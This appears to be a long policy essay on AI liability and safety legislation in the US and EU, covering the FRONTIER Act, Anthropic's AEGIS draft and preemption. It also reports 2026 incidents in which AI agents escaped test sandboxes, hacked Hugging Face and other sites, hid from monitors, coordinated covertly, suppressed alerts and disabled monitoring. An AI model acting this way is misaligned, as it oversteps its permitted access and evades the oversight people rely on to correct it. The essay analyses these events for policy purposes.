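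The developer would still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless national law removed that defence. This could matter a lot for a model with a dangerous ability that no test had revealed. The directive compensates only people, not companies, so a business hacked by an AI agent would need another kind of claim. The AI Liability Directive would have helped such businesses by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Neither directive required insurance, so neither addressed a disaster that costs more than the developer is worth.

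### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a model and to tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. The strictest duty would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a reviewer, licensed by the Commerce Department, to report at least every six months on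 whether their safeguards were good enough.

The bill defines good enough safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is weaker than it sounds, because a model can meet it without precautions that are well worth their cost. The invented model carries $10 billion of expected harm, and $4 billion of precautions would remove $8 billion of it. If the model brought $20 billion of benefits, it would pass without those precautions.

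A developer could also disagree with its reviewer. It would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the reviewer's recommendations, and the Commerce Department would receive the reviewer's opinion of that response. The bill sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing a review or misreporting its results, but none for rejecting the recommendations. That might change once the department wrote its regulations, which must cover when corrective action is mandatory and what a safety plan has to contain. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the minimum contents of a plan as binding on developers. But the section of the bill that penalises bad plans doesn't mention those minimum contents, so a company could contest a fine.

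**Emergency orders.** The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". It uses SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe but has an unusual definition of imminent, which requires "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of such a catastrophe, so on a literal reading, the risk has to exist now but the disaster could be months away.

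The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, without warning the company if there was no time. The order would last at most 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. No court could review the provisional order until a final order followed, except on constitutional claims. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could face up to ten years in prison.

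In the invented case, staff noticed the questions about toxic gas in May. The company wouldn't have had to report them, because they don't fit the bill's definition of a critical safety incident. But if the company was in the top tier, its reviewer might have found the questions in the records. A reviewer that judged the danger imminent would have had 72 hours to tell the Secretary, who could have ordered the company to block such questions in June. No American law in the table has a comparable process for issuing an order in response to a warning.

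*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Trahan has since been reworking the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January has to start again in the next one.

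### Other proposals in Congress

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it would do before harm | What it would do after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced; the reworked version is only reported | Plans, audits, reviews and emergency orders | Keep existing injury law |
| Senate draft | Drafted; contents known from news reports | A duty of care and a power to block releases | Not reported |
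| Cantwell's framework | An outline, not a bill | Prompt incident reports | No specific liability rule reported |
| AEGIS Act | Anthropic's draft, not introduced | Plans, outside evaluation and a judge's order | Keep state liability law |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025 | Nothing | Let victims sue over defective AI products |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October 2026 | Court orders against attempted hacking | Civil and criminal liability for hacking |
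| CLAIM Act | Proposed by Trahan | Nothing reported | Let victims sue over hacking by AI agents |

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the government could also block some models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court, according to the Reuters report *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). These terms were still under negotiation in September. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*, in The News International, reported that the senators had a draft by October.

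The effect of a duty of care depends on who can enforce it. If the government could sue before an accident, as SB 1047 would have allowed, a court would have to judge a company's precautions in advance. If only victims could sue, the duty would add little to ordinary negligence law. It isn't clear from the reports who could enforce the duty.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework on 7 October. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists what developers would have to report promptly under the framework, including loss of control over agents, dangerous hacking abilities and the failure of critical safeguards. These reports would alert the government to many near misses. In a September post on X that Rozen quoted, Cantwell also called for scientists at the national laboratories to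 test the most powerful models.

The three liability bills would apply mainly after harm. The AI LEAD Act, by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue developers in federal court. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* lists the possible grounds: faulty design, missing warnings, broken promises about the product, and unreasonable danger. A company that substantially modified someone else's system could also be liable. The families from the railway station might argue that a model without a filter for questions about chemical weapons was badly designed.

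Hawley's newer bill with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, covers only hacking. According to MeriTalk, a developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it did not take reasonable precautions. Attorneys general could seek court orders over attempts as well as successful attacks, so the bill could apply to an intrusion that did no damage. Executives could also face prison, which is one of Shavell's remedies for harms too large for a company to pay for.

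Trahan's CLAIM Act would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue operators and developers, according to Crowell & Moring. It is probably the draft that *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) attributed to an unnamed House Democrat in October.

### Anthropic's AEGIS draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing lawmakers its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly examine the companies and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

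The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model. The judge could do so only if a catastrophe, defined as over 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, was foreseeable and imminent. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story based on Politico's report, adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The attack in the invented case used poisonous gas, and chemical weapons aren't on that list, so the judge couldn't have stopped the model even if everyone had seen the attack coming.

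Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticised the thresholds because they wouldn't let the government block a model that might kill only a few people. The duties to test and report would still apply to such a model. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 use the same ones, so the thresholds don't explain why many people consider the AEGIS draft weak.

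Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and gave the company some credit for proposing it. But he found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two important ways: it gives the government almost no power to write detailed rules, and its emergency power is harder to use. He thought the reason might be that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse both powers. He preferred the draft's rules on evaluators' access to information, but thought that without government licences, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome reviews. California's Senate Judiciary Committee had raised a similar worry about SB 813.

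Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, agreed with Bullock's analysis but was much angrier. He mainly objected to the combination of two provisions. One appears to stop states from suspending a dangerous model, even through their own courts. The other makes it very hard for the federal government to suspend one, because the head of the agency would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court wouldn't defer to that judgment. The court would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but the draft has no matching instruction about the harm from leaving the model running. Calvin concluded that the law would leave people "less protected against catastrophic risks" than they are now. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, published in the newsletter thezvi, collects both men's comments.

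Calvin's argument is strongest if state courts would use the power they might lose. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, eight states that are suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. A court may refuse, but under Calvin's reading of the draft, it might not have the power to grant such an order.

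Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft was an early version for discussion and didn't contain everything the company wanted. He said a court should apply a meaningful standard before halting a model, but agreed that it couldn't be so strict that nobody ever used the power. Anthropic planned to rewrite the section on state law to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Cimino also thought it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, which came from California law. He pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model, which matters because public release isn't the only source of danger.

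In the reply, Cimino said the draft wouldn't replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. That is hard to reconcile with Politico's report that the draft would bar every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model. The federal government had suspended Anthropic's most advanced models that June, so the company has a direct interest in how Congress decides who holds that power.

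Anthropic's 2024 proposal for California would have kept officials from judging a safety plan's contents before harm occurred, but let them act against an imminent catastrophe. The AEGIS draft keeps much of that approach. It would give officials little power to set a plan's contents and let them seek to stop a model only when the danger was imminent. Its main addition is regular examination by outsiders.

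The 2024 proposal also made a developer's poor plan count against it in court after a catastrophe. No similar provision appears in reports of the AEGIS draft, and Cimino said the draft preserves state common law on liability. Victims could therefore still sue for negligence, but the draft wouldn't add the incentive Anthropic once proposed as a substitute for official judgment.

The draft is also weaker than the company's more recent proposals. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published in June, also covered automated AI research. In it, Anthropic suggested that an agency might fine a company or prohibit further releases when an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even if the risk wasn't imminent. Anthropic presented this as one of several options, so the draft doesn't break a firm promise on this point.

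### What would happen to state laws

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, is the main concession that supporters of federal safety rules may have to make to win Republican votes. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers related to outside audits, incident reports and publishing information about catastrophic risks. Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws it has in mind. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal act instead.

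Laws that apply to everyone would remain in force, so the railway station families could still sue for negligence. A state could probably also make frontier developers strictly liable for disasters, as the Future of Life Institute proposes, because liability isn't one of the three areas.

Trahan told Hendrix (2026) that she would accept preemption only with "the strongest possible federal standard", and she called preemption without a meaningful standard a moratorium. The interview, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, was about the larger June draft from which the FRONTIER Act came. That draft would have let preemption expire in December 2029, to force Congress to reconsider. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no expiry date for its preemption section, so if the federal rules turned out to be weak, states would have to wait for Congress to fix them.

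Anthropic's position has shifted more. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Its June 2026 framework opposed preemption unless a federal law matched or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. The AEGIS draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York, argued that the draft is weaker than the framework and so fails Anthropic's own condition for preemption.

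The case for one national rule is reasonable, because a company that has to write three similar reports for three states may take up time its safety staff could use better. Trahan's reworked version would get much of the benefit of a single rule by setting a federal minimum, while letting a state go further if it thought the minimum was too low.

### Trump and the White House accord

President Trump has preferred voluntary commitments to laws. On 29 September 2026, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so neither the government nor a victim can take a company to court for breaking it, though Trump called it morally binding.

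These commitments overlap with what SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act require, which suggests that the companies can tolerate audits. The accord's weakness is that a company can leave when keeping its commitments becomes expensive. Under that kind of pressure, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development.

Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI rules and called people who want a slowdown "negative forces". He has also tried to weaken state AI laws. In December 2025, he ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

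Lau and colleagues report that the November midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Overcoming a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. Trump could therefore block a strong law unless many Republicans voted against him, although he might sign a weaker one that also overrode state laws.

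### What each measure punishes

A company might publish a plan that never mentions a filter for questions about chemical weapons, follow that plan, and release the model. Of the enacted laws, only the EU AI Act clearly allows a fine in this case before anyone is hurt, because it requires the developer to actually reduce the risk. The Senate's duty of care might allow one too, depending on who could enforce it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a reviewer would probably criticise the missing filter, but a fine would depend on regulations that don't exist yet.

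SB 53 and the RAISE Act would penalise the company only if it had promised the filter and failed to use it. SB 315's audits would make such a failure easier to find. The AEGIS draft also relies mainly on plans and outside evaluation. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes an analyst for a technology trade group who complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". The description is fair, but a law that penalised only tangible harm would not apply until after the attack.

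The Product Liability Directive, the AI LEAD Act and, as far as its contents are known, the CLAIM Act apply only after damage occurs. The same is mostly true of the AI Agent Accountability Act, except for its court orders against attempted hacking. A developer with no filter might owe nothing under any of them until somebody used its model to do harm. None of the laws or bills here is known to require insurance or to charge a developer for the larger disaster that a near miss showed was possible.

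## Whether smaller harms come first and lead to correction

A government that waits for harm is counting on a smaller harm to arrive before the catastrophe, on somebody to notice it and trace it to AI, and on a company, court or legislature to act on it in time. Rules made in advance depend least on these steps, while Weil's plan needs much the same ones, because a developer pays near-miss damages only after a near miss.

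The three chances multiply. If each step has an 80 percent chance of going right once the earlier ones have, the chance of a correction is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

So someone who is fairly confident about every step should still expect the process to fail about half the time. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but in 2026 AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission many times, and those incidents give some evidence about each step.

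### The breaches of 2026

The most serious incident was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software, without all the safeguards it uses for the public. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out, and from 11 to 13 July about 700 of them took part in the attack, looking for answers to the test.

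The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July and told the public the next day.

Other cases came to light later.

| What the agents reached | Developer | When | When the public learned | Known damage |
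|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations | Anthropic | From April | 30 July | A harmful software package ran on 15 systems |
| RubyGems, a registry of software packages | OpenAI, according to independent researchers | May | Later, through those researchers | The registry paused new sign-ups |
| A German wiki for programmers | OpenAI | About two months, including June | 4 September | More than 15,000 unwanted edits |
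| Australian government websites | OpenAI | June | By the autumn | Access to non-public data |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | 11–13 July | 16 July, and 21 July from OpenAI | Agents ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories |

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the details of Anthropic's breaches. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes the RubyGems attack, which OpenAI says it is investigating. One of the Australian sites contained health information, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during tests. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* lists Google among the companies that reported similar incidents.

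None of these incidents came close to the legal thresholds for a catastrophe. Baker Botts noted in November that those the companies had disclosed involved no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. So smaller harms came first, and from several companies, as people who favor waiting had predicted.

Weil thinks punitive damages work best when near misses greatly outnumber catastrophes, so the number of warnings also matters. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models got around monitors or safeguards, most of them unpublished and with no known tangible harm. But many of these are weak warnings. An agent that fills an old wiki with notes has shown that it will ignore limits, but not that it could shut down a hospital. Nearly all the cases also concern computer systems, so they provide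 little evidence about whether a smaller harm would come before an engineered pandemic.

### Six weeks of missed signs

OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed, and the security team rebuilt it. The people in charge of the response didn't understand what the agents had been doing, so the tests resumed, and the attack began within days.

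OpenAI has since found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The company was already monitoring many of its training runs this way, but not these tests. Victims of the breach could therefore easily name monitoring as a reasonable precaution that OpenAI had failed to take. This weakens one of Weil's arguments for strict liability, that victims of an AI system could rarely name such a precaution.

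The German wiki episode was a different failure, because some people at OpenAI seem to have noticed it and the company kept quiet. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that outside researchers pieced the episode together and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Representative Greg Casar had asked the company after the July attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer.

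OpenAI has since become more open. It disclosed six more incidents on 16 September and set up a reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 25 September it had notified dozens of outside organisations, including governments and universities, that its models might have affected them (MeriTalk, *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*). But California says the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests and made only 27 cases public (SGGP, 2026, *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*). The company reported the 80 cases itself, and they are not confirmed attacks.

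No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The EU AI Act gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days for the most severe ones. The European Commission confirmed that it received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. A duty to report is imposed before harm occurs, but people who prefer to wait still have good reason to support it, because others can't learn from a warning that a company keeps to itself.

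Learning from an incident also takes an investigation. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It gave them a few days in its offices and limited their review to roughly the week of the attack. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access. Federal plane crash investigators don't depend on the airline's goodwill. The closest federal equivalent for computer security was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Trump administration cut in January 2025.

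### How the companies responded

OpenAI made substantial changes within weeks. It now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In May and June, warnings had gone unheeded for weeks. Faster detection is possible. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute spotted OpenAI models misbehaving in one of the institute's own evaluations on 28 July and contained them within about an hour.

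OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and had delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

No court or official had ordered these costly steps, and they support the view that companies will correct themselves after a warning that does little harm. But the first correction wasn't enough. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The company stopped that run and paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then cancelled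 the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI decided when to stop and will decide when to restart. Under the race model, a rival that had paused alone might have felt more pressure to resume. It is also hard to know how much the threat of liability contributed, because the companies faced bad publicity and alarm among their own staff at the same time. Some AI companies are responding to liability by shifting it to others. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract can't bind outsiders who never signed it, such as Hugging Face.

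### Lawsuits and inquiries, but no federal law

Hugging Face reported the attack to the police, but its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. It claims as its loss the staff time it spent explaining the attack to regulators and the public, according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*, and it wants a court order against further intrusions. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". News reports of the incidents don't mention compensation to any victim. A court would have had little basis for awarding near-miss damages here, because the main victim didn't bring the case.

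Several states had acted before that. In late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack, and other attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents, according to Axios. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states seeking answers from the company (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Florida later asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that an outsider had approved. On 16 November California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance.

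Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation. If each of the 80 cases counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which OpenAI would hardly notice. The state could argue for a much higher count. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and change how it works, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A court order could matter far more than the fine. OpenAI replied that California had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has found. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

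US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September. On 30 September he chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents and called for new rules. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his stance as at odds with much of his party and the White House. The same day, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it can't be counted as a response to the breach.

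By early December, Congress had passed no binding law on frontier AI. An Associated Press story on WFTV quoted Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, as saying there was "a perception that we haven't done anything". Democrats plan to make AI a priority when they take control of Congress in January. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk.

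### Laws that followed earlier disasters

Four and a half months without a law is not long by historical standards.

| Disaster | Deaths | What followed | Months | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, a toxic medicine, 1937 | More than 100 | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | About 9 | A reform bill, introduced in 1933 |
| Thalidomide, a sedative that harmed unborn children; withdrawn in West Germany in November 1961 | Thousands of babies worldwide | US drug amendments, October 1962 | About 11 | Senate hearings on the drug industry, from 1959 |
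| Three Mile Island reactor accident, March 1979 | None at the time | New safety rules, and a June 1980 act requiring emergency plans | About 15 | A similar near miss in Ohio in 1977 |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, March 1989 | None in the grounding | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | About 17 | Oil spill bills since the 1970s |

The drug and oil laws all grew out of proposals that had been stuck in Congress for years, and the disasters mainly added the votes needed to pass them. No member voted against the Oil Pollution Act in its final votes, after more than a decade of failed bills. Congress now has several AI bills waiting, so it might move quickly after something worse than the Hugging Face attack.

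The delay mattered less in the older industries because their technology changed more slowly. Oil tankers didn't become much more powerful between 1989 and 1990, but the length of tasks AI models can manage would double about four times in 17 months if the recent trend continued.

Old laws were also a poor fit for new harms. In 1937 it wasn't illegal to sell a medicine without testing whether it was poisonous. The government could punish the manufacturer only for calling its product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The company paid a fine of about $26,000. California's use of unfair competition law against OpenAI looks similar, although the state also has a more direct claim in public nuisance.

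The American experience with thalidomide is the best example of a society learning from a smaller harm. After a poison killed people in 1937, legislators passed a law in 1938 that required evidence of safety for drugs in general instead of banning only that poison, so the law also worked against a danger nobody had foreseen. It let an official named Frances Kelsey refuse to approve thalidomide until the manufacturer provided better evidence of safety. Fewer than twenty American cases are known. In West Germany the drug was on sale for four years, and worldwide more than 10,000 babies were born with malformations. Supporters of early rules can also cite this case, since Kelsey stopped the drug before it reached the American market.

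The reactor accident shows how a company can fail to use a warning. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, a valve of the same type stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made a similar mistake with the cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, so the core survived. An engineer at the firm that designed both reactors warned his colleagues in writing, but nobody passed the warning to the operators in Pennsylvania. OpenAI's staff had much less time between their first warning and the attack, but they lost the information in much the same way.

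### The disasters missing from the list

All four cases come from societies that survived to write the law, which would be true however dangerous the world was. Suppose half of all possible catastrophes destroyed the society they struck and half led to sensible reforms. Historians would study only the second half, and might conclude that disasters reliably lead to reform. The record is useful evidence of what legislatures do after a disaster they survive, but not of how likely they are to survive the next one.

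Disasters that changed the law are also easier to remember than those that didn't. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a much larger oil spill than the Exxon Valdez's. The House passed an offshore safety bill that summer, but the Senate didn't. Federal agencies tightened their own rules, but Congress left in place a $75 million cap on an offshore operator's liability for economic and environmental damage, which did not cover cleanup costs. BP, which was leasing the rig, chose to waive the cap. So even a deadly and very visible disaster may not lead Congress to fix the liability rules.

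### Catastrophes that might give no warning

A biological attack is probably the worst case for anyone relying on early warnings, because a virus that spreads between people cannot be counted on to cause a small, recognizable outbreak first. If it dies out after a few infections, doctors may mistake it for an ordinary illness. If it keeps spreading, the first harm anyone notices may already be the start of a pandemic.

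Poison gas doesn't spread from person to person, so a smaller attack is more likely to come first, but investigators may misread it. In June 1994 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. Nine months later the cult used the same gas on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

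On loss of control, the clumsiness of the 2026 agents is reassuring in one way. Roughly half of their accounts on the German wiki had names that referred to OpenAI, and their activity crashed a service inside the company. But they also shared advice on hiding from human monitors, and when moderators deleted their pages, one agent told the others how to carry on. OpenAI's own tests found that the written reasoning of its Astra model reveals much less about possible misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did. In October the company reported that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. If these trends continue, more capable systems will cause larger harms and leave fewer traces of the smaller ones. As Weil accepts, a system would have a reason to wait if it understood that an early failure would lead to new controls.

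Large cyberattacks are different because there have already been many warnings, but the step from smaller incidents to a catastrophe could be quick. The attack on Hugging Face took about two and a half days. If agents did the same to many banks and hospitals at once, the earlier incidents would have helped only if the government had already acted on them. According to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026), Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds told the White House in November that defences were "not keeping pace" and asked for security standards for agents.

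### Good rules and hurried ones

People who would wait argue that legislators learn from harm what to regulate. The events of 2026 give them some support, because legislators who acted early guessed wrong about where the danger would appear. California and New York wrote their laws mainly with released models in mind, but the Hugging Face attack came from a test inside a company. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these incidents.

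But a disaster can also push through rules that have little to do with its cause. Thalidomide was unsafe, yet the 1962 amendments are best known for requiring companies to prove their drugs worked, an idea from the earlier hearings. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs each year. Other researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes, and patients also gained from no longer paying for drugs that did nothing.

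The Oil Pollution Act addressed the problem more directly. It required double hulls, which would probably have reduced the Exxon Valdez spill. It also made shipowners prove they could pay for damage and raised the limits on their liability. But it gave the industry until 2015, 26 years after the accident, to retire the last single-hulled tankers.

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a structured test, and an unreleased model caused most of the damage, so the bill might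 not apply to the attack that prompted it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, would cover models that a company uses only internally, but it developed from a draft written before the attack.

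## Whether danger can be judged before harm occurs

A law passed before a catastrophe depends on a judgment about what a model might do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report, produced with help from more than 100 experts, recommends neither course.

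Good tests would ease the dilemma by giving governments evidence of danger before anyone is hurt. Researchers tested frontier models more thoroughly in 2026 than ever before, with mixed results.

### What the tests have found

The UK government's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* in April 2026. Anthropic's model solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute then built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours of work for a skilled person. Mythos Preview captured the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

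The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. So the result is good evidence that the model could take over a small, poorly defended network, but it doesn't show that the model could break into a bank's network.

A later test by the institute measured what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The Next Web reported in September, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, that the institute had tested OpenAI's model before release with its filters for hacking requests switched off. In 29.2 percent of the simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its task by tampering with software they relied on, though nobody had asked it to. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3 percent of runs. Even the lower rate matters if a company runs many agents at once, since 6.3 percent of the roughly 1,200 agents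 in OpenAI's July evaluation would be about 75.

Results in biology have been less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over the summer of 2025, they attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models. The main outcome was completion of the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet-only group achieved. The difference was not statistically significant.

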